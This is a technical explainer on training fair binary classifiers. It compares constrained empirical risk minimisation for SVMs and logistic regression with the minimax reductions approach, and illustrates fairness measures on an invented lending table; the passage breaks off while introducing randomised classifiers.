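# Training fair classifiers by constrained empirical risk minimisation or by reduction to minimax optimisation

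## The learning problem and the fairness constraints

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use such rules to approve or refuse loans, employers to screen applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These rules are usually trained on past data to minimise mistakes overall. A rule with few mistakes overall can still approve one group of people far less often than another, or concentrate its mistakes on one group. Fair classification is the study of how to train classifiers so that some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, is equal or nearly equal across groups.

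Deleting the group label from the data does not solve the problem, because other features, such as a postcode, often reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called these redundant encodings. Researchers have therefore put the fairness requirement into training itself, in two main ways that start from the same optimisation problem. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, and Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, trained standard classifiers under a simplified fairness constraint. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, recast the task as a game and solved it by training an ordinary classifier many times on reweighted data.

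### Training by minimising average loss

Each training example consists of features x (income, payment history and so on), a true label y, here +1 or −1, and a group. A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, the intercept. It predicts +1 when the score is above zero and −1 otherwise. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, a straight line when there are two features.

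What matters is the error on future cases, the probability that the prediction differs from the label. Nobody can compute that probability, since the distribution of future cases is unknown, so the learner works with an average over the n examples in hand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a given set of models, the one with the lowest value of

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is a loss function that scores each prediction against its label. The natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. As a function of w and b it is a staircase, and minimising it is intractable in general. Two smoother losses usually stand in for it:

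hinge loss: max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}

log loss: ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the point moves away from the boundary on the correct side. The hinge loss is 0 and the log loss is about 0.13 when the product is 2. Both losses are about 0.5 when the product is 0.5, which means the prediction is only just right. If the product is −1, the prediction is wrong, and the hinge loss is 2 and the log loss about 1.31.

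A linear support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w, which discourages overfitting. Logistic regression converts the score f(x) into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), that the label is +1. It minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed label. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses labels 0 and 1 and writes the same log loss as ln(1 + exp(f(x))) − y·f(x). Donini and colleagues halve the usual hinge loss.

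Both losses are convex in w and b. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also its global minimum, so a solver that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest value. A constraint preserves this guarantee only if the values of w and b that satisfy it form a convex set.

### Three definitions on one table

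Take an invented lender with 1,000 past applicants, 700 in group a and 300 in group b, and suppose the lender knows who would have repaid. A classifier makes these decisions:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Would repay (y = +1) | 350 | 120 |
| Would repay, approved | 280 | 90 |
| Would default (y = −1) | 350 | 180 |
| Would default, approved | 70 | 18 |
| Approved in total | 350 | 108 |

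Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The rates here are 350/700 = 0.50 and 108/300 = 0.36, a gap of 0.14. Some authors compare the rates as a ratio instead, 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. This ratio would fail the American "80% rule" for hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Zafar and colleagues target a general version of this rule.

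Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, concerns only the people who would repay. It holds when every group has the same true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive. The lender's rates are 280/350 = 0.80 and 90/120 = 0.75, so the gap is 0.05.

Equalised odds, from the same work, also requires the groups to have equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive. Here the rates are 70/350 = 0.20 and 18/180 = 0.10, so the lender violates equalised odds by more than it violates equal opportunity. Comparing only creditworthy applicants would not reveal the gap in false positive rates.

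The three definitions can disagree about which classifiers are acceptable. Half of group a would repay, but only 40% of group b would. A perfect classifier would approve exactly those people, satisfying equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly but violating demographic parity by 0.10. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for this. They also object, as Cynthia Dwork and others had before them, that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

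That argument assumes the labels can be trusted. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a medical school that built an automatic screening system from its records of manual screening. The screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers, and the system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. Applying equal opportunity to those records would mean treating the old rejections as correct. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend matching overall rates where past decisions may have been biased, and using criteria based on error rates where reliable labels exist. The choice is up to whoever sets the policy, and the training methods can enforce either kind of criterion.

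### The constrained problem

Whichever definition one picks, the goal has the same form:

minimise error(f) subject to |rate(a) − rate(b)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap one will tolerate. Setting ε to zero is rarely sensible on a finite sample. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give the case of two positive examples in one group and three in the other. The true positive rate can then be 0, 1/2 or 1 in one group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the other, so the two agree only when the classifier approves all of these people or none of them.

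One could also add the gap to the objective as a weighted penalty. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a constraint is more practical, because a limit on a rate means the same thing however many other limits the model must meet, whereas the weights of several penalties interact in ways that are hard to predict.

Agarwal and colleagues write the constraint more generally, as a set of linear inequalities on averages of the predictions within parts of the data. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all fit this form. Predictive parity compares how often positive predictions are correct in each group. It does not fit, because it averages over the examples that the classifier labels positive, and that set changes with the classifier.

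Rates are hard to optimise because they count yes-or-no decisions. If the lender shifts its decision boundary slightly and no applicant crosses it, every rate in the table stays the same. If one creditworthy applicant in group b crosses it, that group's true positive rate jumps by 1/120. The gradient of a rate is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives a gradient-based solver no direction in which to move.

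Rates are not convex either. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score exceeds a threshold. A very low threshold approves everybody and a very high one approves nobody, so the gap in approval rates is zero in both cases. Halfway between them, the gap may well be the 0.14 shown in the table. The two extreme thresholds then satisfy the constraint while their average violates it, so the set of permitted thresholds is not convex.

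Making the score continuous does not make the fairness constraints convex. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) considers constraints on a clipped score, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 near the decision boundary and is constant on either side. These constraints are still non-convex, and the paper uses convex substitutes in its experiments.

Woodworth and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained to minimise the convex hinge loss, requiring only that the yes-or-no predictions satisfy equalised odds approximately. They proved that, if a standard conjecture about random logical formulas is true, any method that comes within 1/8 of the best achievable loss, with a violation below 1/8, needs exponential time in the worst case. The result does not rule out methods that do well on ordinary data, but it explains why nobody offers a fast method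 with an unconditional guarantee.

Researchers can still apply mixed-integer programming, which searches over discrete choices, to the exact problem. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, note that this method struggles with large datasets and that convex substitutes have become the dominant approach. For neural networks, whose ordinary training problem is already non-convex, *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found no algorithm with guarantees in the general setting. Linear SVMs and logistic regression are easier because only the fairness constraint makes their training problem non-convex.

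The two approaches differ from this point on. Constrained ERM replaces the yes-or-no prediction in the constraint with a function of the score that is easier to optimise, then solves the resulting problem directly. The solver therefore controls the gap in scores between groups rather than the gap in decisions that a regulator or auditor would examine.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the rates as they are and allow randomised classifiers, which draw one classifier from a list for each prediction. A lender that tosses a coin between approving everybody and approving nobody approves half of each group on average, so the gap stays at zero, whereas averaging the two thresholds would open it. Because rates average in this way, the problem over randomised classifiers is convex, and one can solve it as a game in which one player chooses the classifier and the other sets the penalties. However, as Cotter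 and colleagues point out, the method assumes a solver that can find the best classifier for given costs, and that solver still has to handle the steps created by yes-or-no decisions. In practice, the solver is an ordinary training routine such as logistic regression, which minimises a smooth loss instead.

Both approaches need each person's group during training, but not when the classifier makes its decisions. Post-processing adjusts a finished classifier, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group, so it needs each person's group at decision time.

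### Two measures of violation

Papers in this field report unfairness as a single number, but the numbers are not always comparable. Donini and colleagues use the difference of equal opportunity (DEO), the absolute gap between the true positive rates of two groups. The lender's DEO is 0.05. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) keeps the sign of the difference, which shows which group is favoured, and defines a corresponding score for demographic parity.

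Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population and report the largest deviation:

max over groups of |rate(group) − overall rate|

With two groups, the conversion depends only on the groups' shares of the population. If a makes up 70% of the population and b 30%, the overall rate is 0.7·rate(a) + 0.3·rate(b). Group a's rate then differs from the overall rate by 0.3 times the gap, and group b's by 0.7 times the gap. The smaller group always has the larger deviation. A maximum deviation of 0.05 in positive rates therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07, and the lender's gap of 0.14 corresponds to a maximum deviation of 0.098.

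For two groups of equal size, the deviation is half the gap. The same classifier can therefore appear up to twice as fair in one paper as in another, and a tolerance of 0.05 in the scheme of Agarwal and colleagues is looser than the same tolerance on a gap between groups. With more than two groups, the ratio of gap to deviation is not fixed, but the gap between any two groups is at most twice the largest deviation.

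Equalised odds is more complicated because it involves two rates. Woodworth and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps, which for the lender is the 0.10 gap in false positive rates. Agarwal and colleagues take the largest deviation across groups and labels, and the relevant shares are now those within each label. Group a supplies 350 of the 530 people who would default, or 66%, so the violation is 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.066.

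### Minimax optimisation and minimax group fairness

The word "minimax" has two uses in this literature. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a method of solving the problem, in which one player picks a classifier to minimise an objective and the other picks penalties for violated constraints to maximise the same objective. The goal is still low error subject to a limit on differences in rates.

Minimax group fairness is a different goal. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed it for classification, and in its plain form it reads

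minimise over classifiers the maximum over groups of error(group)

so that the group with the highest error does as well as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, defend it on the ground that equalising errors may mean raising the error of the group that is easier to predict, with no benefit to anyone else. They cite systems that predict which children are at risk of harm, where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged and making predictions worse for some of them helps nobody.

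In the lender's table, the classifier misclassifies 140 of the 700 people in group a (20%) and 48 of the 300 in group b (16%). Minimax group fairness would therefore focus on reducing the error rate of group a. But group a also has the higher approval rate and the higher true positive rate, so by the standards of demographic parity and equal opportunity, group b is the disadvantaged group.

The confusion is understandable because Diana and colleagues also solve their problem as a two-player game, with repeated training on reweighted data, and cite Agarwal and colleagues for the technique. But results about one goal do not carry over to the other. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) proved that plain ERM already achieves minimax group fairness on the training data when the features reveal the group and the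 set of models is rich enough. Deep decision trees are rich enough, but linear classifiers in general are not. The same conditions do not guarantee that ERM achieves demographic parity. The lender's perfect classifier has zero error in both groups, the best possible minimax result, but its approval rates still differ by 0.10.

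## Writing the constraint into SVM and logistic regression training

Constrained ERM limits the difference between the groups' average scores, which changes smoothly with the weights, and leaves the practitioner to check the effect on the rates. Zafar and colleagues derived such a constraint from covariance, and Donini and colleagues derived one from a definition of fairness in terms of loss. For linear classifiers, the main difference is that Zafar and colleagues average the scores of everyone in a group, while Donini and colleagues average only those of its truly positive cases.

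### Bounding the covariance

Let z be 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and let z̄ be the average of z, which is group a's share of the data. Zafar and colleagues measure the unfairness of a decision boundary by the covariance between z and a person's signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on the approving side and negative on the other. For linear classifiers they use the score f(x) as the distance, although the two are strictly only proportional. Fair logistic regression is then the problem

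minimise (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(xᵢ)))

subject to −c ≤ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)·f(xᵢ) ≤ c

The fair SVM adds the same two inequalities to the usual SVM training problem. Both are linear in w, so the permitted weights lie between two parallel hyperplanes. This set is convex, so a standard convex solver can find the optimum.

Splitting the sum by group shows what the constraint does:

covariance = z̄(1 − z̄) · (mean score of group a − mean score of group b)

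Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that the covariance constraint is equivalent to a limit on the gap in mean scores. The intercept adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of the gap.

The factor z̄(1 − z̄) matters when choosing c, because the same c can be 25 times looser on one dataset than on another. For the lender with 70% of applicants in group a, the factor is 0.21, so c = 0.021 allows the mean scores to differ by 0.1. The same c allows a difference of 0.084 with two groups of equal size, and about 2.1 with a minority of 1%.

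A given value of c does not correspond to a fixed ratio of approval rates either. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues saw the ratio rise as c fell, but they could not derive the relation, which depends on the classifier and the data. Equal approval rates also do not guarantee a covariance near zero, even on a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do. Suppose half of group a scores 3 and the other half −1, while half of group b scores 1 and the other half −1. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but their mean scores are 1 and 0, so the constraint with c = 0 would exclude this classifier. In practice one has to train at several values of c and measure the approval rates each time.

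On artificial data with two features, lowering c rotated the decision boundary away from its unconstrained position, and the rotation was larger when group and label were more strongly correlated. The rotated boundary put less weight on features that separate the groups.

Zafar and colleagues also turn the problem round:

minimise |covariance| subject to loss(w) ≤ (1 + γ)·L*

where L* is the lowest achievable training loss and γ is the extra loss one will accept. They had in mind the "business necessity" clause of American discrimination law. It allows an employer to justify some disparity on grounds of performance, provided the disparity is as small as those grounds permit. If only one classifier achieves L*, setting γ to zero simply returns that classifier.

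The limit on loss can also apply to each person separately. In one experiment, this constraint preserved all of the ordinary classifier's acceptances in the non-protected group, so parity had to come from accepting more people. The resulting classifier was less accurate at the same ratio of acceptance rates.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, added the covariance constraint to an SVM and measured each group's welfare by how many of its members received a positive prediction. Tightening the constraint raises the learner's loss whenever the constraint affects the solution. They proved that a fair SVM with a non-zero tolerance can always be tightened in a way that leaves neither group better off. In some cases, tightening leaves both groups with fewer positive predictions. They demonstrated this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns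 more than $50,000.

The covariance with everyone's score is a stand-in for demographic parity. For error rates, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, count only the people whom the classifier gets wrong. In the version for false negatives they replace the score with

min(0, f(x)) for a truly positive case, and 0 for a truly negative one

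This quantity is zero when the classifier approves a creditworthy applicant, and it becomes more negative the further a rejected one lies from the decision boundary. Equal false negative rates mean equal true positive rates, so the constraint is a way to pursue equal opportunity.

The new constraint is not convex. The covariance adds min(0, f(x)), which is concave in the weights, for one group and subtracts it for the other, so it mixes concave and convex terms. Zafar and colleagues solve the problem by convex-concave programming, which replaces the part that breaks convexity with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. The solution can depend on the starting weights.

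### Deriving FERM

Donini and colleagues wanted a constraint for equal opportunity that stays convex. They start from a general definition. Let L_a(f) be the average loss of f over the positive examples of group a, and L_b(f) the same for group b. A classifier is ε-fair if

|L_a(f) − L_b(f)| ≤ ε

With the 0–1 loss, L_a is the share of group a's creditworthy applicants whom the classifier rejects, and the left-hand side is the DEO. Fair empirical risk minimisation (FERM) minimises the average loss over all training examples subject to this constraint, which is also computed on the training data. Donini and colleagues proved that FERM is consistent, meaning that its solution approaches the required fairness and the best achievable loss as the amount of data grows. But the problem is still intractable with the 0–1 loss.

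Two substitutions make it solvable. In the objective, the hinge loss takes the place of the 0–1 loss, as in any SVM. The same replacement would not work in the constraint, because L_a − L_b would then be one convex function minus another, which is not convex in general. In the constraint Donini and colleagues use the linear loss

(1 − y·f(x))/2

For a positive example, this loss is 1 at a score of −1 and 0 at a score of 1, matching the 0–1 loss at both. It falls linearly between those scores and is negative for scores above 1.

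The average linear loss over group a's positive examples is (1 − their mean score)/2. When one subtracts the same expression for group b, the ones cancel and half the gap in mean scores remains. For a linear classifier, a mean score is just the score of the mean. If u_a and u_b are the average feature vectors of the two groups' positive examples, and u = u_a − u_b, then

|L_a(f) − L_b(f)| = ½·|w·u|

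The intercept has again cancelled. Donini and colleagues absorb the factor of one half into ε and write the final problem as

minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖w‖² subject to |w·u| ≤ ε

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. They use the hinge loss for ℓ. The log loss would give a fair logistic regression with the same constraint.

The covariance of Zafar and colleagues would give the same constraint, up to the factor z̄(1 − z̄), if it were computed over positive examples only. Computing u from all examples in each group, instead of only the positive ones, gives a constraint for demographic parity. Equalised odds needs a second vector, computed from the negative examples, and a second inequality. With more than two groups, the mean over each group's positive examples has to match that of a chosen reference group, so k groups give k − 1 conditions.

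Like c, the tolerance ε limits scores, not rates. Halving every weight and the intercept halves w·u and changes the loss, but leaves every decision the same. Donini and colleagues bound the DEO by the gap in linear loss plus a second term, which measures how far the positive examples' scores lie on average from their predicted labels, +1 or −1. One can compute this term after training. If it is large, a classifier can meet the constraint exactly and still have a large DEO.

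### Orthogonality and the removed feature

Setting ε to zero turns the constraint into w·u = 0, so w must be perpendicular to u. Since w is also perpendicular to the decision boundary, the boundary runs parallel to u. Changing a person's features in the direction of u then leaves their score unchanged, and the average positive cases of groups a and b get exactly the same score.

Suppose the lender uses two standardised features, income x₁ and payment history x₂. Creditworthy applicants average (2, 1) in group a and (1, 1.5) in group b. Those in group a earn more and those in group b have the better payment history, so

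u = (2, 1) − (1, 1.5) = (1, −0.5)

The condition w·u = 0 becomes w₁ − 0.5·w₂ = 0, or w₂ = 2w₁. An ordinary SVM with weights (2, 1) would give the two averages scores of 5 and 3.5, before adding the intercept. The weights (1, 2) satisfy the condition and give both averages a score of 4.

For linear models Donini and colleagues turn this into a preprocessing step. One solves the condition for a single weight wᵢ, choosing the feature i with the largest entry of u in absolute value so as not to divide by something close to zero:

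wᵢ = −Σ wⱼ·uⱼ/uᵢ (summing over all j other than i)

Putting this into the score gives

w·x = Σ wⱼxⱼ + wᵢxᵢ = Σ wⱼ·(xⱼ − xᵢ·uⱼ/uᵢ)

which is an ordinary linear model on new features

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ·uⱼ/uᵢ

The transformed data has one fewer feature, and the weights on the new features are unconstrained. For the lender, i = 1 and the only remaining feature is x̃₂ = x₂ + 0.5·x₁. Its average over creditworthy applicants is 1 + 0.5·2 = 2 in group a and 1.5 + 0.5·1 = 2 in group b. Any linear model trained on this feature therefore gives creditworthy applicants in both groups the same average score, whatever the loss function.

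Anyone implementing this step should use the published version of the paper, because the preprint by Donini and colleagues inverts the last ratio, with uᵢ/uⱼ instead of uⱼ/uᵢ. For the lender, the inverted ratio would give x₂ + 2x₁, which averages 5 in group a and 3.5 in group b.

When the SVM penalises large weights, the preprocessing differs slightly from the constrained problem. An SVM trained on the new features doesn't penalise wᵢ, even though wᵢ still affects the score. In the lender's example, this only rescales the penalty by a factor of 1.25. With more features, the SVM penalises some directions of w less than others. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same classifier with the preprocessing as with the constraint.

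Removing a dimension can also greatly reduce accuracy. If the lender used only a credit score, and creditworthy applicants in the two groups had different average scores, the constraint at ε = 0 would force the score's weight to zero and everyone would get the same decision. With hundreds of features, losing one matters much less. Donini and colleagues also ran the preprocessing with Lasso on a medical dataset with 279 features and only 452 patients. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. The resulting sparse model will usually still depend on the removed feature xᵢ, because xᵢ is mixed into every new feature for which uⱼ is not zero.

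They allow the group itself to be one of the features, and the derivation then has a simple reading. Code the group as s = +1 for a and s = −1 for b, so that its entry in u is 2. Solving for the weight of s gives

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − s·uⱼ/2

which moves the two groups' features towards each other until their positive averages coincide. The classifier has the same weights for everybody, but its threshold differs between the groups. As in post-processing, this requires each person's group at decision time. Where the law forbids treating people differently by group, the lender would have to leave s out of the features and use it only to compute u.

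### The kernel version

A kernel SVM can learn a curved boundary. It maps each x to a longer vector φ(x), possibly of infinite length, and separates the classes linearly in that space. It computes only the inner products k(x, t) = φ(x)·φ(t), which measure how similar two cases are, and never φ(x) itself. The vector u is now the difference between the groups' averages of φ(x), again over positive examples.

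The best w is a weighted sum of the training points, Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), so the solver looks for the coefficients α. The fairness constraint becomes

|Σ αᵢ·(average similarity of xᵢ to a's positives − average similarity of xᵢ to b's positives)| ≤ ε

and is linear in α. At ε = 0 one can instead change the kernel and leave the SVM software alone:

k̃(x, t) = k(x, t) − (φ(x)·u)(φ(t)·u)/‖u‖²

φ(x)·u is the average similarity of x to group a's positives minus its average similarity to group b's. The new kernel removes the component along u from every φ(x). This projection leaves the penalty on w unchanged, unlike deleting a feature, so training with the new kernel solves the constrained problem exactly.

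The fairness constraint makes a kernel SVM need more computation for each prediction. An ordinary kernel SVM has to store only its support vectors, the training points with non-zero coefficients. The fair version also has to compare each new applicant with the positive training examples of both groups, because u is built from all of them.

### Matching the spread of scores

Equal mean scores guarantee little about approval rates at a particular threshold. If scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 2 in group a and 1 in group b, a lender with a threshold of 0 approves half of each group. If the lender later raises the threshold to 1, it approves 31% of group a and 16% of group b.

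Olfat and Aswani wanted SVMs that stay fair at every threshold, partly because a lender could otherwise choose the threshold to discriminate. They first derived the constraint on mean scores in a new way, by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a linear bound that holds when scores are between −M and M. Taken literally, the derivation limits the gap in mean scores to M(Δ − 1), where Δ is the permitted gap in approval rates. This is negative for any Δ below 1, so no classifier could satisfy it. They instead treated the limit as a free tuning parameter, and they called the constraint fairly weak.

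Their addition is a limit on the difference in variance. If Σ_a and Σ_b are the covariance matrices of the features in the two groups, the scores have variances w·Σ_a w and w·Σ_b w, and the new constraint is

−s ≤ w·(Σ_a − Σ_b)w ≤ s

where s is now the tolerance. The matrix Σ_a − Σ_b usually has both positive and negative eigenvalues, since group a's features vary more in some directions and group b's in others. The constraint is therefore not convex. Semidefinite programming, a standard way to relax quadratic constraints of this kind, had no consistent effect on fairness or accuracy in their tests.

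The chosen method, called spectral, splits the matrix into the part with positive eigenvalues and the part with negative ones. Each part gives a convex function of w, and the constraint limits the difference between the two functions. Starting from an SVM with only the mean constraint, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats until it converges to a local minimum. A weight μ in the objective controls how heavily a difference in variance is penalised, and μ = 0 gives the SVM of Zafar and colleagues. The method also has a kernel version, and averaging over only the positive examples would move it towards equal opportunity.

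Olfat and Aswani compared the two SVMs on 6,497 wines, grouped into red and white, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, grouped into renters and home owners. They measured fairness by the largest gap between the groups' positive rates at any threshold. A small increase in μ often improved both fairness and accuracy, while a large one generally improved fairness but reduced accuracy. Evidence from two datasets is limited, but it shows that matching means had left some avoidable unfairness.

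### Continuous outcomes and attributes

The methods so far sort people into two classes and a few groups. Many attributes, such as age or income, do not come in groups, and many predictions are numbers. Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend FERM to these cases by dividing both the outcome and the attribute into bins. Within each outcome bin k, they compare the average feature vectors u of people in different attribute bins p and q:

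Σ over k, p and q of |w·(u_{k,p} − u_{k,q})| ≤ ε

With two bins for each, this is the linear constraint for equalised odds. The problem remains convex, and Oneto and colleagues pass it to a commercial solver.

They tested it on crime rates in American communities and on the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa. For each outcome bin, their measure of unfairness compares how often each group's predictions fall in the right bin. With two groups, ten outcome bins, ε = 0 and a Gaussian kernel, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on the crime data while the average percentage error rose from 8.9 to 9.0. On the student data, unfairness fell from 0.12 to 0.06 and the error rose from 13.7 to 14.1.

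The number of bins matters a great deal. With twenty outcome bins, unfairness dropped further, to 0.04 and 0.03, but the errors rose to 14.8 and 22.4. The errors may have risen because more bins impose more equations on w. At ε = 0, each outcome bin adds one equation for each attribute bin beyond the first. Ten outcome bins and five attribute bins give up to 40 equations, more than the 35 attributes recorded for each student, and could force all of a linear model's weights to zero. Oneto and colleagues report results with five attribute bins only for the Gaussian kernel, which has far more dimensions. With that kernel and the percentage of black residents as the attribute, unfairness on the crime data fell from 0.17 to 0.05 and the error rose from 8.9 to 10.5.

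Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, handle continuous attributes such as age without bins. They fit a regression that predicts the attribute from the features, then project the direction defined by its weights out of the data, as FERM does with u. The remaining data may still reveal the attribute, so they repeat the process several times.

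Störck and colleagues contribute a way to do this on the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all training points, so that any kernel method can use the result. The ordinary procedure inverts a matrix with one row per training point, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of points, though an approximation avoids this. The method does not optimise any particular fairness measure, which makes it flexible but also means that the training problem has no tolerance like ε. The user chooses the number of projections and then measures the outcome.

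Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, use a penalty instead of a constraint. Generalised linear models turn a linear score into an expected outcome, and include logistic regression as well as models for counts and for several classes. For people with the same true outcome, the penalty is the average squared difference between the score of a random member of one group and that of a random member of another. This average has two parts:

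(gap in mean scores)² + variance of the difference

The first part is the square of the gap that FERM constrains. Adding the variance let Do and colleagues prove that a constant times the penalty bounds the squared gap in expected outcomes. The penalty is a convex quadratic function of the weights. Training on the 45,222 records of Adult took about 16 seconds.

A drawback of the variance is that the penalty does not vanish when the groups have identical distributions, although Do and colleagues state that it does. If two groups are each split evenly between scores of 0 and 2, the average squared difference between a random member of one and a random member of the other is 2, even though the groups are indistinguishable. A heavy penalty therefore pulls everyone's scores together, which can reduce accuracy without making the groups any more equal.

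### Returning to non-convex constraints

A weakness of all the linear constraints is that one very high score can offset several low ones. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a smooth non-convex function of the score, and applies this to models up to deep neural networks. For an SVM or logistic regression, this change would remove the guarantee of a global optimum.

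Others keep the problem convex and change the form of the constraint. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* starts from a ratio, requiring group a's average clipped score σ(f(x)) to be at least r times group b's. Because σ(t) = 1 − σ(−t), this is the same as

r·(b's average of σ(f(x))) + (a's average of σ(−f(x))) ≤ 1

No term has a minus sign any more, so replacing σ with a convex function makes the constraint convex.

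### Requirements at training and at prediction

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint (Zafar and colleagues) | Everyone's group; a convex solver | Features only |
| Covariance of misclassified cases (Zafar and colleagues) | Everyone's group and reliable labels; convex-concave programming | Features only |
| FERM (Donini and colleagues) | Group of the positive examples; a convex solver, or preprocessing at ε = 0 | Features, plus the group if it is one of them; the kernel version also needs stored training examples |
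| Spectral SVM (Olfat and Aswani) | Everyone's group; a sequence of convex problems | Features; stored training examples for the kernel version |
| General FERM (Oneto and colleagues) | Everyone's attribute, and a choice of bins; a convex solver | Features, plus the attribute if the model uses it |
| Null-space projection (Störck and colleagues) | Everyone's attribute; the full kernel matrix | Similarities to the training examples |
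| Convex penalty (Do and colleagues) | Everyone's group; Newton's method | Features only |

FERM for equal opportunity needs the least group data, since u depends only on positive examples. A lender that asked past borrowers for their group after they had repaid could compute u without knowing the group of anyone who defaulted. The sample for estimating u is also smaller, with 350 people in group a and 120 in group b in the lender's data. Any error in either group's average changes the direction that the classifier has to ignore.

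## Turning the constrained problem into a minimax game

Constrained ERM limits the groups' mean scores because a solver cannot easily limit their rates. Agarwal and colleagues limit the rates themselves, but enforce the limit outside the training step. They convert it into a penalty on each prediction, train an ordinary classifier with those penalties, measure its actual rates, and adjust the penalties before training again. Any training routine that accepts weighted examples works, including logistic regression and linear SVMs.

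### Constraints as linear inequalities

Agarwal and colleagues label the classes 1 and 0 and write h(x) for the prediction of a classifier h. Their constraints combine averages of the form

μⱼ(h) = average of gⱼ over the examples in Eⱼ

Here Eⱼ is a part of the data fixed in advance, such as "group a" or "people in group b who would repay". The quantity gⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on a person's features, group, label and prediction. If gⱼ is the prediction itself, μⱼ is the rate of positive predictions within Eⱼ. A table of coefficients M then combines the averages into constraints, with one row for each:

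M·μ(h) ≤ c

For demographic parity with two groups, the averages are the positive rates μ_a and μ_b and the overall rate μ. Since each inequality limits a difference in one direction only, two groups need four:

μ_a − μ ≤ ε

μ − μ_a ≤ ε

μ_b − μ ≤ ε

μ − μ_b ≤ ε

The lender's approval rates are 0.50 for group a, 0.36 for group b and 0.458 overall, so the left-hand sides of the four constraints are 0.042, −0.042, −0.098 and 0.098. The first and fourth exceed ε = 0.01, which means the lender approves group a too often and group b too rarely.

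Equalised odds applies the same four inequalities within each label, for a total of eight. Equal opportunity uses only the four for people who would repay. Equal error rates can also be written in this form, with gⱼ = 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. The 80% rule can too, because the coefficients can be any numbers. For group b, it becomes 0.8·μ_a − μ_b ≤ 0.

Predictive parity and calibration do not fit, because the set of people each one averages over changes with the classifier. Calibration requires that, among people given the same predicted probability, the same share be truly positive in every group.

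Suppose one classifier approves 10 people in a group, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Their precisions, the shares of approved people who repay, are 0.9 and 0.5. A lender that tosses a coin to choose between them approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay, so its precision is 0.54, not the midpoint of 0.7. Rates over a fixed set of people do average to the midpoint, and the rest of the method depends on that.

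A minimum precision is easier to impose because the constraint is linear. For example, "at least 80% of approved applicants repay" means that 0.8 times the share of applicants approved must not exceed the share who are approved and repay. Cotter and colleagues include precision among the goals that can be expressed as constraints on rates, but they warn that such constraints may not carry over well to new data. A constraint that requires equal precision across groups without fixing its value cannot be linear.

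### Prices and the saddle point

Let Q be a randomised classifier that uses classifier h with probability Q(h). Its error and its rates are weighted averages:

err(Q) = Σ Q(h)·err(h)

μ(Q) = Σ Q(h)·μ(h)

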